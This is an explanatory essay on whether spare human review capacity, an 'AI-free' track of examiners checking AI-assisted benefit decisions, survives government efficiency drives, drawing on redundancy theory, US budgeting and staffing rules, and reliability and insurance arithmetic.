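# Whether spare human review capacity survives government efficiency drives

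## What spare review capacity is and why it is exposed to cuts

Spare human review capacity is the staff in a public body who can check its decisions, or take over making them, when the usual process goes wrong. It matters more now that agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) tools for work that people used to do alone. An agency that keeps some people working without the tools can catch the tools' mistakes and carry on if the tools fail. In an ordinary year, though, these people seem to do little that others have not already done, so a government looking for savings may well cut them first.

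In a hypothetical example, an agency decides 100,000 disability claims a year. An AI tool summarises each file and drafts a decision, which an examiner reads, corrects where necessary and signs. Each examiner closes 1,000 claims a year this way, so the agency employs 100 of them. It also employs five examiners who never see the tool's output. They read the medical records and employment histories themselves, which is slower, and each closes 400 claims a year. The agency draws 2,000 claims a year at random and sends them to these five as well as to the ordinary examiners, so two people decide each of these claims separately.

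A public body's *review capacity* is the trained people, time and authority it has for checking decisions, complaints, filings or sites. All 105 examiners are part of the agency's review capacity. Time and authority count because an examiner who has four minutes for a file, or who may not overturn a draft, can do little reviewing. Five of the examiners work on an *AI-free track*, a stream of cases that people decide or check from the original evidence, without seeing or using AI output. This is stricter than having a "human in the loop", a person who approves or corrects what an AI system produces. The other 100 examiners are all humans in the loop.

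Two older terms from the study of organisations describe what the five add. *Redundancy* means that more than one person, unit or system can do the same job, so the job still gets done if one fails. *Slack* means resources beyond the minimum that current output requires. The agency could issue its 100,000 decisions with 100 examiners, so by that measure the other five are slack. Some definitions of slack are more favourable than others. Nonprofit Quarterly, in *Organizational Slack or Goldilocks and the Three Budgets*, adopts a 1981 definition by the management scholar Bourgeois, "a cushion of potential resources" for adapting to pressure, which presents slack as useful. Osamu Suzuki, who writes on innovation in firms, prefers a 1963 definition by Cyert and March as more neutral. They define slack as the gap between what an organisation has and what it must pay to hold its members together.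 An agency can have redundancy without slack if two examiners can each do the other's work but both are busy all day. Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, appears to treat the two as the same, explaining slack as hidden reserves "(or redundancies)".

### The track as a check and as a fallback

The five examiners have two jobs, and it is easy to argue about one while meaning the other.

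As a check, the track finds errors in the AI-assisted decisions. An ordinary examiner decides a claim with the tool, and one of the five decides the same claim from the evidence without knowing the first result. When the results differ, a senior examiner reviews the file to settle which was wrong, and sometimes it is the one reached by hand. Suppose this shows that 60 of the 2,000 AI-assisted decisions, or 3 percent, were wrong. Because the agency drew the claims at random, it can infer that roughly 3,000 of the year's 100,000 decisions were wrong, though not which ones. If the 60 have something in common, such as a type of medical form that the tool misreads, the agency can search for other decisions with the same problem and repair the tool. A handful of people can do this for a very large agency because the precision of the estimate depends mostly on the sample size and hardly at all on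 the total number of claims the agency decides, although rare errors require a larger sample than common ones.

As a fallback, the track lets the agency keep deciding claims when it can no longer use the tool. The supplier may withdraw the tool, an intruder may have tampered with it, or the agency may have stopped trusting it, possibly because of what the check found. Examiners must then decide every claim by hand. At 400 claims a year each, all 105 examiners would decide 42,000 claims while 100,000 came in, and the backlog would grow by more than 4,800 claims a month. To keep pace, the agency would need 250 examiners, 145 more than it has. These figures assume that the ordinary examiners still know how to decide a claim unaided. If they don't, the agency has only five people who do, and in a year those five can decide about one week's intake.

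The check takes five people and the fallback takes 250, so each needs its own justification. The risk of an outage doesn't explain why the agency should stop at five people, since five would barely make a difference during an outage. The cost of 145 idle examiners doesn't weaken the case for the check either, because the check needs only five people.

### Why the track is easy to cut

The cost of the five appears in every budget. They are a little under 5 percent of the examiners, and without them the agency would still issue 100,000 decisions, at a lower cost per claim. The benefit is much harder to measure, because most of it consists of errors and stoppages that did not happen. Defenders of the track can cite the 60 wrong decisions on record. But neither the agency nor the claimants know which later decisions were correct because someone had repaired the tool. A year in which the track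 finds nothing may mean that the tool is working well, but it makes the track's budget harder to defend. The fallback has no visible benefit until the tool goes down. Cutting the track even makes the agency's error figures look better, because fewer errors are found when nobody is looking for them.

*The loss of capacity in public organisations* (2021), a summary by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) of a paper by Christopher Ansell and colleagues, describes the same difficulty for public agencies in general. The loss of a capacity often comes to light only after an accident or failure. Agencies struggle to justify in advance the people they keep for rare events, and it is easier to judge afterwards whether those people could have coped. The loss of capacity may also be out of proportion to the cuts. An agency can absorb some staff losses by economising or using up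 its slack, so the first round of cuts may look harmless. Further rounds put the remaining staff under strain, and some of them leave too. If so, a budget office that judges by the first round will conclude that cutting was safe.

Public managers often reduce slack on purpose. Busch (2002), in *Slack in public administration*, observes that this is the aim of many techniques of the "new public management", the movement to run public bodies more like businesses. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (2023), announcing a paper by Nigel Ball and Loic Menzies on British public services, objected that a service with just enough resources for the essentials has nothing in reserve when something goes wrong. Ball and Menzies blame the problem on a flawed understanding of "waste".

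An *efficiency drive* is a government-wide campaign to cut staff or spending on the grounds that government can do the same work for less. It can turn the general suspicion of slack into an instruction to cut it. President Trump's executive order *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (2025) requires US agencies to write annual staffing plans in which they seek to "eliminate duplicative or unnecessary functions and positions". Read literally, that phrase covers the five examiners, because the check works by having the same claim decided twice. The order does not single out review, and an agency could still argue that the duplication is necessary, but it would be up to the agency to make that case.

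Agencies may also turn to AI because they have lost staff, and then fewer people are left to review more output. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal personnel policy, lost 35 percent of its staff between the end of 2024 and March 2026. Its 2027 budget proposal includes using more AI to help offset the losses, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Warns OPM Workforce Cuts Could Worsen Longstanding Skills Gaps* (2026), which draws on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress.

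Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". K. Sophie Will (2026) reported the remark in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, for the trade publication FedScoop. Rojas would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor the department's networks continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of humans in the loop at the same event. One official's remark at a conference is not department policy, and Rojas seems to have had IT security in mind more than decisions about people. Still, he was ready to give up the cheaper safeguard, which is having someone check an AI tool's output. A department that cannot spare staff for that is unlikely to pay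 someone else to redo the work without the tool.

### Where the evidence comes from

Few public bodies run a track they call AI-free, so there is little direct evidence of what happens to one during cuts. Most evidence comes from comparable capacity, and each comparison has limits.

Second reviewers, who go over cases a colleague has already decided, are closest to the check, although a reviewer who has read the colleague's answer is less independent than the five examiners are. Surge staff, whom an agency hires or borrows when work piles up, resemble the fallback. Their record can show whether a public body finds extra staff in time, but it has little bearing on whether hidden errors come to light. Internal watchdogs, such as the inspectors general in US departments, examine the agency itself more than its individual cases. Inspectors, whom ANZSOG gives as the typical means by which a regulator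 monitors the bodies it oversees, are the loosest comparison, because an inspector is often the first and only official to look at a site. If an agency loses inspectors and a disaster follows, that is stronger evidence for looking once than for paying someone to look a second time.

### How US agencies get money and lose staff

Most of this evidence is American, and understanding it requires some knowledge of how a federal agency is funded and staffed. An agency spends under an *appropriation*, a law that lets it spend a stated sum for a stated purpose, usually for one year. Congress typically grants a lump sum for each account, which may cover something as broad as salaries and expenses (Saturno and Lynch, *The Appropriations Process*, 2023). The agency may not spend more than the sum, and with some exceptions it may not spend less or use the money for another purpose. It has more freedom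 within the account, where it divides the money among its programs and activities and has limited authority to move money from one purpose to another (Congressional Research Service, *The Executive Budget Process*, 2025).

Congress would give the invented agency a sum for salaries and expenses that included the five examiners' pay. Unless the law mentioned the track, managers could probably close it without a vote in Congress, as long as they spent the money on other permitted work. The appropriations committees could ask the agency to run the track in the reports that accompany their bills. Saturno and Lynch note that agencies tend to follow such reports, but a report binds an agency only if the law itself adopts its wording.

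An agency can also lose money after Congress has appropriated it. A *rescission* is a law that cancels an earlier appropriation. In an *impoundment*, the executive withholds or delays appropriated money. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 allows the President to withhold funds temporarily or to propose that Congress cancel them. When Congress is late with its annual spending bills, as it often is, it passes a stopgap law called a continuing resolution. According to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026), this keeps most programs at the previous year's rates and generally restricts new ones. *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, in International Business Times UK, reported that by the end of November 2026, two months into the fiscal year, none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law and the stopgap was due to expire on 11 December. Under a stopgap, an agency may be able to continue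 an existing AI-free track but may have to wait to start a new one.

Staff leave by several routes, and most of them involve no decision about whether the agency needs the job. *Attrition* is the ordinary loss of people who retire or resign. A *hiring freeze* turns attrition into a cut, because the agency may not replace the people who leave. Under the October 2025 order, an agency generally needs approval from a committee that includes its deputy head and chief of staff to fill a vacancy, though the White House exempted immigration enforcement, national security, public safety, and any hiring that the law requires. *Deferred resignation* was a 2025 offer of paid leave to federal employees who agreed to resign or retire by a set date. A *reduction in force* (RIF) is the formal procedure for abolishing positions and laying off the people who hold them. In 2025, when staff at 22 large agencies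 fell by 11 percent, RIFs were the smallest of these routes. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) attributes 1.7 percent of departures to RIFs and 34 percent to deferred resignation.

When cuts come through resignations, the choices of individual staff determine which teams lose people. If three of the five examiners took the offer, the track would effectively close, though nobody had decided to close it. A manager under a hiring freeze could revive it only by transferring ordinary examiners to it.

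A RIF is slower and more deliberate. *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026), by OPM's director, sets out the rules that took effect in September 2026. The agency needs a reason, such as lack of work, shortage of funds or reorganisation. It defines a competitive area, the unit or place within which employees compete to keep their jobs, and groups interchangeable jobs inside it. It then ranks the people in each group mainly by their three latest performance ratings, with extra points for veterans. The lowest-ranked are let go first, generally after 60 days' written notice. If the agency will abolish every position in the area within 180 days, it can skip the ranking.

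This puts an AI-free track at risk whichever way the agency sets it up. If the five examiners form their own competitive area, the agency can abolish the whole area without comparing them with anyone else. If they sit among the other examiners, under the same job description, the agency ranks them all together, and a manager who rates people by output will rate someone who closes 400 claims below colleagues who close 1,000.

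### Keep it, cut it or shrink it

Researchers have long disagreed about whether slack helps firms. *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments* (Bradley et al., 2010) describes one line of work in which slack causes inefficiency and another in which it absorbs shocks and leaves room for experiment. The results are mixed, and researchers have partly reconciled them with a curved relationship, in which the effect of more slack depends on how much a firm already has. These findings settle little about public review, because they concern firm performance rather than the accuracy of benefit decisions, but people take similar positions on slack in public review.

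Supporters of spare capacity argue that redundancy makes an organisation reliable even though its parts are fallible, and that an agency needs people who look idle in a good year to get through a bad one. Critics argue that paying twice for the same decision is wasteful, and that the public would gain more if the agency spent the money on quicker decisions or a better tool. A third group would run a small AI-free sample all the time as the check. For the fallback, it would rely on a *reserve* of people who normally do other work but whom the agency can call up for review when needed.

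## The case for keeping it: redundancy as reliability

The argument for keeping spare reviewers is older than the AI tools they would check. Writers on firms, aircraft and government departments developed it from the 1960s onwards. They argued that an organisation with no spare capacity is more likely to fail and less likely to notice that it is failing.

### Slack as a cushion

Richard Cyert and James March, whose definition of slack Suzuki prefers, made the economic part of the case in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, most firms give employees and shareholders more than it takes to keep them, such as higher wages or larger dividends. In a bad year a firm can trim this slack without losing anyone, while a firm that already pays the minimum has to give up people or activities.

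Friedberg applies the idea to materials and working time. Factory departments used to keep unofficial stocks of parts so that a late delivery did not stop production. His public-sector example is French hospitals, which experts feared would collapse during the Covid pandemic. He credits their survival to the extra effort of front-line staff and to the disappearance of bureaucratic complications while senior managers were away. The political scientists Landau and Chisholm (1988) describe the opposite case in *The arrogance of optimism*. In 1983 Chrysler set up an assembly line that kept no stock of parts. A week after the *New York Times* reported on it, a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants where nobody had walked out, because those plants had no parts. The stoppage cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

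These anecdotes show that slack can help, but not how much an agency needs. Not all slack is useful for review, either. An examiner with twenty spare minutes per claim can use them to check a draft, but a generous travel budget doesn't help decide claims. Friedberg also concedes that lean management worked at first because firms had a lot of excess, and says the trouble came when managers kept cutting after it was gone. That is plausible, but it doesn't help a budget office distinguish useful slack from excess.

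### Duplication as a source of reliability

Landau had made a more precise argument in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger. The rudder had malfunctioned, and the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau's explanation was that an airliner is a very redundant system, which makes it both reliable and adaptable.

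Landau thought reformers of public administration wanted the opposite of an airliner. Their ideal agency had units that fitted together exactly and never overlapped, so it would work only if every unit did. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on a defence procurement blog that quotes Landau at length, shows that if each of a process's 100 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole process succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time.

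Landau's alternative came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had proved that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts if it has enough duplicates. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems: Redundancy in Government* (1985) illustrates this with a car, in an example that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces. The car has two brake circuits, either of which can stop it, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 100. A third circuit cuts the chance of total brake failure to 1 in 1,000. Each added circuit costs the same and divides the risk by ten. Landau called these arithmetic increases in redundancy and geometric increases in reliability. He conceded that the cost of a truly fail-safe system might be prohibitive.

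He had a second reason for duplication, which bears more directly on the AI-free track. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes him as writing that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. He argued that every plan is an experiment and so needs a control. Acquisition Talk gives rocket launches as an example. The US Defense Department was paying more than $400 million for an average launch, and it became clear that a launch to low orbit could cost less than $100 million only when SpaceX built a competing rocket. The five examiners in the hypothetical disability agency are such a control. Without them, the agency would have nothing to compare its 100,000 AI-assisted decisions a year with.

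Landau and Chisholm insist that an organisation should find out whether it is effective before it tries to be efficient, since there is little sense in doing the wrong thing more cheaply. An agency that cuts the track and claims to do the same work for less has to know that the work is the same. If it used the track to measure its error rate, closing the track removes the evidence for that claim.

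### What a second reviewer catches

The brake example carries over to review, with some adjustments. Suppose an AI tool drafts 1,000 wrong decisions, and the ordinary examiners who read the drafts catch 900 of them. This first stage misses 10 percent. A second reviewer then decides the same claims from the original evidence, and misses 20 percent of the errors that got past the first stage. If her misses have nothing to do with theirs, 20 wrong decisions remain:

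10% × 20% = 2%

Now suppose that 30 of the 100 errors that got through are ones any reviewer would miss, perhaps because a hospital sent an incomplete record. The second reviewer can do nothing about those. She catches 56 of the other 70 and misses 14, which leaves 44 wrong decisions:

10% × (30% + 70% × 20%) = 4.4%

The second reviewer still removes more than half of the errors that the first stage let through, but more than twice as many remain as would if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. Better training would not close that gap, because even a second reviewer who made no mistakes of her own would leave 30 errors.

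Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables both the main system and its backup. Such failures can outweigh the benefit of duplication. Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, discusses the protection system of a typical nuclear plant, where a common cause was orders of magnitude more likely than coinciding separate faults to disable all the redundant channels.

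Reviewers who never speak to each other and see different paperwork can still miss the same errors, because some claims are harder than others. For example, if half the claims are easy and half are hard, and each of two reviewers misses 2 percent of the errors in easy claims and 18 percent in hard ones, each misses 10 percent on average. Both miss the same error 1.64 percent of the time, rather than the 1 percent expected if their misses were independent, because their misses are concentrated in the hard claims. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood derives the general result for engineered systems that redundancy improves reliability less than it would if failures were independent, whenever the chance of failure varies with conditions in this way.

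He also found a solution, which is to make the components different on purpose. If the claims that were hard for the first reviewer were easy for the second, and the other way round, both would miss the same error only 0.36 percent of the time, less often than if their errors were independent. This is probably the best theoretical argument for having a person check an AI tool's work, since a second copy of the tool would very likely make mistakes on the same forms. The agency would have to measure whether the claims that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for a given tool.

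The same reasoning explains why a reviewer who has seen the AI's answer adds less than one who has not. If the tool's summary leaves out a scan, a reviewer who works from the summary cannot know that the scan exists. A reviewer who reads a drafted refusal also tends to look for reasons to agree with it. Any error that reaches a second reviewer has already got past one examiner who read the draft, so these errors are likely to be the cases in which the draft is most persuasive.

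Suppose the second reviewer reads the drafts and, for half of the 70 errors she could have caught, accepts what the draft says. She lets those 35 through, misses 7 of the other 35, and still can't catch the original 30. She catches 28 errors, compared with 56 for the reviewer who worked from the evidence alone, which leaves 72 wrong decisions instead of 44. The one-half is an assumption, and the true figure would depend on the tool, the reviewer and the time allowed for each file. But any deference to the drafts increases the number of wrong decisions.

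Unlike a second brake circuit, which protects every car that has one, the AI-free track's five examiners re-decide only one claim in fifty. The other 98,000 claims benefit indirectly, when the agency fixes a fault that the sample revealed. The track also misses errors that an examiner and the original decision-maker both make, because their decisions agree, so an agency should treat the track's measured error rate as a minimum. The sample pointed to about 3,000 wrong decisions a year, but if the examiners catch only 56 percent of errors, as the second reviewer did above, the true number is nearer 5,400.

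### Wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act

Reliability is easier to define for brakes, which have one job, than for reviewers, who can err in two directions. A disability examiner may pay a claim that should fail or refuse one that should succeed. A space agency may launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one. Adding a reviewer can reduce one of these errors and increase the other, depending on how the agency combines the two opinions.

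Suppose each of two independent examiners wrongly approves 10 percent of bad claims and wrongly refuses 10 percent of good ones. If the agency pays only when both approve, it pays 1 percent of bad claims but refuses 19 percent of good ones, because either examiner can block a claim. If one approval is enough, it pays 19 percent of bad claims and refuses 1 percent of good ones. The hypothetical agency instead sends disagreements to a senior examiner. If she is also wrong 10 percent of the time, both error rates are 2.8 percent, because the first two examiners agree on the wrong answer in 1 percent of cases and disagree in 18 percent, and she decides a tenth of those disagreements wrongly. *Redundancy in Decision-Making Systems*, an operations research paper, shows more generally how many votes out of a given number to require to make a wrong decision least likely.

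An agency can keep its second reviewers and still treat claimants worse. If the reviewers look only at approvals, as they might in a campaign against fraud, they will wrongly reverse some of them and never catch the claims that were wrongly refused at first. The extra wrongful refusals will look like savings.

Landau and Chisholm's main warning is NASA, whose turn towards efficiency, they write, "virtually guaranteed" the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The launch was certainly an error of wrongly acting, but it is an imperfect example of too little redundancy. The joint that failed had two rubber seals, and NASA listed the second as a backup for the first. The political scientist Scott Sagan recounts, in a passage that Farnam Street reprints, that the unusual cold made both seals less resilient, so the same cause weakened the first seal and its backup.

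### The insurance test

Even a reliable backup may cost more than it is worth. Landau and Chisholm accept that in theory there is an optimum amount to spend on reliability, but they believe such spending usually saves money over a system's life. A simple calculation shows what an agency would have to believe to keep a track as a fallback.

Call the yearly cost of the track C, the chance that the tool fails in a given year p, the loss from a failure without any fallback L, and the share of that loss the track would avert a. Without the track, the agency can expect to lose p × L a year on average. With it, the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − a), but the agency also pays C. The track is therefore worth keeping if

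C < p × L × a

Suppose the spare review track costs $5 million a year, a failure would cost $200 million, and the track would avert half of that loss. It would save $100 million per failure, so it pays for itself if the chance of a failure is above 5 percent a year. This break-even chance is proportional to the track's annual cost and inversely proportional to both the cost of a failure and the share of that cost the track averts.

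| Change from the starting case | Break-even chance of failure per year |
|---|---|
| None ($5 million cost, $200 million loss, half averted) | 5% |
| Cost falls to $2.5 million | 2.5% |
| Cost rises to $10 million | 10% |
| Loss falls to $100 million | 10% |
| Loss rises to $1 billion | 1% |
| Track averts a quarter of the loss | 10% |
| Track averts 80 percent of the loss | about 3.1% |

An agency can find the cost of spare reviewers in its payroll. It can estimate the loss from a tool failure by the number of claims it would fail to decide. It can also get some idea of how much of that loss the reviewers would avert by switching the tool off for a day and counting the claims they decide. But nobody knows how likely the tool is to fail.

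Experience helps less than one would expect in estimating the chance of a failure. If the true chance is 5 percent a year, exactly the break-even point, the agency has a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one. A budget office would see that record as a decade of wasted money. Even if the true chance were 25 percent, five times the break-even point, about one agency in eighteen would go ten years without a failure. Few agencies will have used anything like the current version of a tool for that long. Neither supporters nor critics of the track can therefore show whether the chance is above or below 5 percent.

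The test also counts only the track's value as a fallback. If finding errors through the track is worth $3 million a year to the agency and its claimants, the fallback has to justify only the remaining $2 million, and the break-even chance drops to 2 percent. If it is worth $5 million, the agency should keep the track even if the tool never fails.

The justification for a very small track has to come almost entirely from these errors. If the tool were down for a year, the five examiners would decide only 2,000 of the 60,000 claims that their 100 colleagues could not get to, about 3 percent. If the total loss were $200 million and the chance of failure 5 percent, their value as a fallback would be about $333,000 a year, or $67,000 each, which may well be less than each one's pay and benefits.

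The agency has reasons to pay more than the formula recommends. Homeowners usually pay more for insurance than their expected loss, because they could not bear the full loss at once. Many disability claimants likewise could not bear a year without a decision. The agency, not the claimants, saves the $5 million when it closes the track, and much of the $200 million would fall on people outside the agency.

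### Robustness against thrift

The insurance test measures everything in dollars, but some of what is at stake can't be measured that way. In *A Public Management for All Seasons?*, a study of the new public management, Hood (1991) sorted the values in arguments about public administration into three families. The first is about keeping government lean, and failure means waste. The second is about keeping it honest and fair, and failure means bias or abuse of office. The third is about keeping it robust, and failure means breakdown or catastrophe. Hood lists redundancy, meaning backup systems that duplicate normal capacity, as a classic expression of the third.

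Hood regarded all three families of values as mainstream, each with its own standard of success. Defenders of an AI-free track, who often have to justify it as an exception to good management, can therefore present it as good management of a different kind. The track fits two of the families, because the check protects claimants from arbitrary decisions and the fallback protects the service from collapse.

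The values also call for different ways of running an agency. A lean agency keeps slack low and measures output, while a robust one keeps slack relatively high and pays more attention to inputs and process, partly because people under heavy pressure to raise measured output are more likely to pass on false information. The five examiners close the fewest claims, so they look like the disability agency's worst performers by the lean standard, but they may be among its most useful by the robust one.

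Hood suspected that one way of organising can often satisfy two of the three values, but hardly ever all three. He classed the business-style reforms firmly as lean, and one of the seven doctrines he identified in them is greater "discipline and parsimony in resource use". But he presented the conflict between values as a hypothesis, and said that researchers had yet to find out whether governments were achieving thrift at the expense of fairness and resilience.

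Governments pay for redundancy when they fear the failure enough. Acquisition Talk blames the planning system of Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, for rooting out duplicate weapons projects. A commenter on the post replied that McNamara also gave the country the nuclear triad, its separate forces of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, which is among the most expensive forms of duplication. If so, careful planners will accept redundancy when they are shown that it protects against a large loss, which is harder for a benefits agency to show.

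### Switching over and staying competent

The reliability arithmetic depends mainly on the assumption of independence, but the fallback depends on two other assumptions. The first is that the agency can switch to it. Accendo Reliability's *Common mode failures* gives the example of a backup generator, which needs a device to sense that the main power has gone and start the engine. If the event that cut the power also disabled that device, the generator won't start, even though nothing is wrong with it. Similarly, if the disability agency kept its medical records inside the AI supplier's system, an outage would cut off the evidence as well as the drafts, leaving 250 trained examiners with no records to review.

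The agency also has to notice that something is wrong. This is easy if the tool stops working, but much harder if it keeps producing fluent drafts that have become less accurate, for example after an update. In that case, managers rely on the track's check to know when to start the fallback. An agency that kept a long list of people to call up, but closed the track to save money, might never learn that it needed them.

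The other assumption is that the reviewers stay good at the job. Most of the fallback staff would be ordinary examiners, who get no daily practice in working without drafts. If their skills faded so far that the fallback averted a quarter of the loss instead of half, the break-even chance of failure would double from 5 to 10 percent, with no change in the payroll. If the second reviewer in the earlier example also began to miss 50 percent of the errors she could have caught, instead of 20 percent, 65 wrong decisions would remain instead of 44. A staffing report would not show such a decline, because every post would still be filled. The agency would have to test its examiners to detect one, for instance by slipping in claims whose right answer it already knows.

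## The case for cutting it: redundancy as waste

Critics can accept the reliability arithmetic and still want to cut spare capacity. They doubt that agencies spend redundancy money on redundancy, and they doubt that a second reviewer behaves like a second brake circuit. Economists raised the first doubt in the 1960s and 1970s. The second comes from later work on accidents and on how agencies behave when they share a task.

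### Waste inside organisations

Economists traditionally looked for inefficiency in markets, where distorted prices send resources to the wrong uses. In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, Leibenstein (1966) reviewed the evidence and found these losses trivial. He thought organisations lost far more by getting less out of their people and equipment than they could, which he called X-inefficiency. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1982), he put this loss at up to 30 times the loss from distorted prices. He explained that employment contracts leave a lot unspecified, people choose how hard to work, and firms don't really maximise profits. Perelman (2011) notes in *Retrospectives* that Leibenstein expected X-inefficiency wherever competition was weak.

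The hypothetical disability agency faces almost no competition, because a claimant who is tired of waiting can't take her claim to a rival. An examiner's contract sets her hours and pay, but it can't specify how carefully she reads a scan. If firms sheltered from competition waste effort, a budget office has good reason to expect the same of a sheltered agency.

The paper met fierce criticism, above all from the economist George Stigler. He objected that the missing output had gone into something else people wanted, such as an easier working day, and that economists called this waste only because they had not counted it. Defenders of spare reviewers similarly point out that a tally of closed claims leaves out accuracy. But taxpayers want to pay for accuracy, not for easier days for examiners, and the tally doesn't show which they are getting.

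William Niskanen explained in 1971 why an agency would not tell the legislature what its work costs. *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (Doran 2011) summarises his model, in which a legislature buys services from a single agency and only the agency knows their cost. Suppose the legislature would pay up to $120 million for a disability agency's work, which the agency could do for $100 million. Niskanen's official asks for the full $120 million and spends the difference on additional services that are worth less than they cost, perhaps a second review of every claim. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that officials would rather have the surplus itself, the gap between the budget and the lowest possible cost, to spend on things they value, such as extra staff and lighter workloads.

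The two theories give a budget office different reasons to suspect the five examiners on the AI-free track. They may do real work that is not worth its cost, as Niskanen's theory suggests, or the track may just be a comfortable place to work, as Migué and Bélanger's suggests.

Niskanen wanted more duplication, which makes him an awkward source for anyone arguing to cut it. He thought that agencies competing for the same programs would reveal their true costs and work for smaller budgets, and that a variety of methods could protect services such as national defence from a catastrophic failure. But the five examiners are not competitors in his sense, because they and the other 100 report to the same director, and the director gains nothing by letting one group expose the other. The five would come closer to Niskanen's remedy if they worked for a separate body with its own budget.

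### Why outsiders struggle to tell useful slack from waste

The agency says its five examiners are slower than their colleagues because they read the original evidence. That may be true, or perhaps they could close 600 claims a year instead of 400 and nobody has ever pushed them to. The budget office sees 400 claims a year in either case, and the people who know which explanation is right have jobs that depend on the answer.

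Asking the agency to justify the track doesn't help much, because the agency would say it guards against rare and hidden failures whether or not it was useful. If the budget office thought beforehand that half of all such units were worth their cost, and every unit gives the same defence, it should still think so afterward. The absence of failures doesn't prove anything either, for the same reasons that the chance of a tool failure is so hard to estimate.

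If a budget office cannot audit hundreds of small units, it might reasonably cut 5 percent from each and restore the money where something goes wrong. This is the best argument for blunt cuts. The method works for a call centre, where the queue lengthens within days, but it works badly for spare human review, because the errors reviewers would have found go unnoticed once the review stops.

An agency can give outsiders better evidence than its own word. An outside auditor could test examiners on claims with known answers, the same test that reveals fading skills, and publish how many they got right and how long they took. If they did well at 400 claims a year and much worse at 600, that would justify the slower pace with evidence a wasteful agency could not easily fake. An agency that refused such a test would give the budget office a reason to cut.

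### When a second checker makes things worse

Even genuine redundancy can backfire. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure and described three ways this might happen.

The first is that an added part can itself cause the whole system to fail. Sagan's example, in an extract that Farnam Street reprints, is an aircraft engine that explodes or catches fire and destroys the others. He assumes that 40 percent of engine failures do this. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that each engine has a 10 percent chance of failing. It then has a 4 percent chance of failing catastrophically and a 6 percent chance of merely stopping. An aircraft with *n* engines crashes if any engine fails catastrophically or if all of them stop:

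chance of a crash = 1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

The chance is 10 percent with one engine, 8.2 percent with two, and 11.5 percent with three, so having three is worse than having one. Boeing used this type of analysis, with realistic figures, when it chose to put two engines on the 777.

An extra reviewer is less dangerous than an extra engine because she can't cause her colleagues' work to fail. She is still one more person who could leak medical records, and she gives the agency one more set of procedures to keep up to date. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, accept that duplicate parts rarely fail independently but conclude that adding one still generally makes a system less likely to fail, though they have reservations about the cost.

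Sagan's second mechanism is shirking. Unlike brake circuits, people know when a colleague will check their work, and some take less care as a result. In the earlier example, the first stage of review missed 10 percent of errors. If two independent reviewers relax until each misses 32 percent, together they miss about 10 percent, so the agency pays two reviewers for the accuracy of one careful reviewer.

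How much people relax is an empirical question, and Sagan had to assume an answer. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) shows how much the result depends on that assumption. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thinks a proportional reduction is more plausible, and tries both 15 percent and 5 percent. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

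| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15 percent | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard improves security in all three columns, even on Sagan's assumption, but the columns diverge from the third guard onwards. If reviewers behave like guards, shirking is therefore a better argument against a third or fourth layer of checking than against a second. Bunn found no public data on which column is closest to the truth. He suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, although guards who know they are being tested have less reason to shirk.

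The design of the AI-free track also limits shirking. The agency re-decides one claim in fifty, and an ordinary examiner doesn't know which of hers it will choose. She has little reason to rely on a colleague who will never see the other 49, and she may take more care if she hears about the mistakes in the one that is re-decided. Shirking is a greater worry for the human in the loop, because an examiner who opens a finished draft knows that the tool has already processed the file. That gives her the same excuse to relax that a second guard gives the first.

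The third mechanism is that people who feel protected take more risks. Sagan's main example is again the *Challenger* launch. Four senior managers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, had supported a postponement because of the cold, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second seal. Other accounts of that night put more weight on pressure to launch, or on NASA's habit of treating a risk as acceptable until someone proved otherwise. A manager at the disability agency could make a similar mistake. If told that examiners need more than four minutes for a file, he might answer that the track will pick up any problems. But the track covers only 2 percent of claims, and it would pick up problems only after the agency had sent out the decisions.

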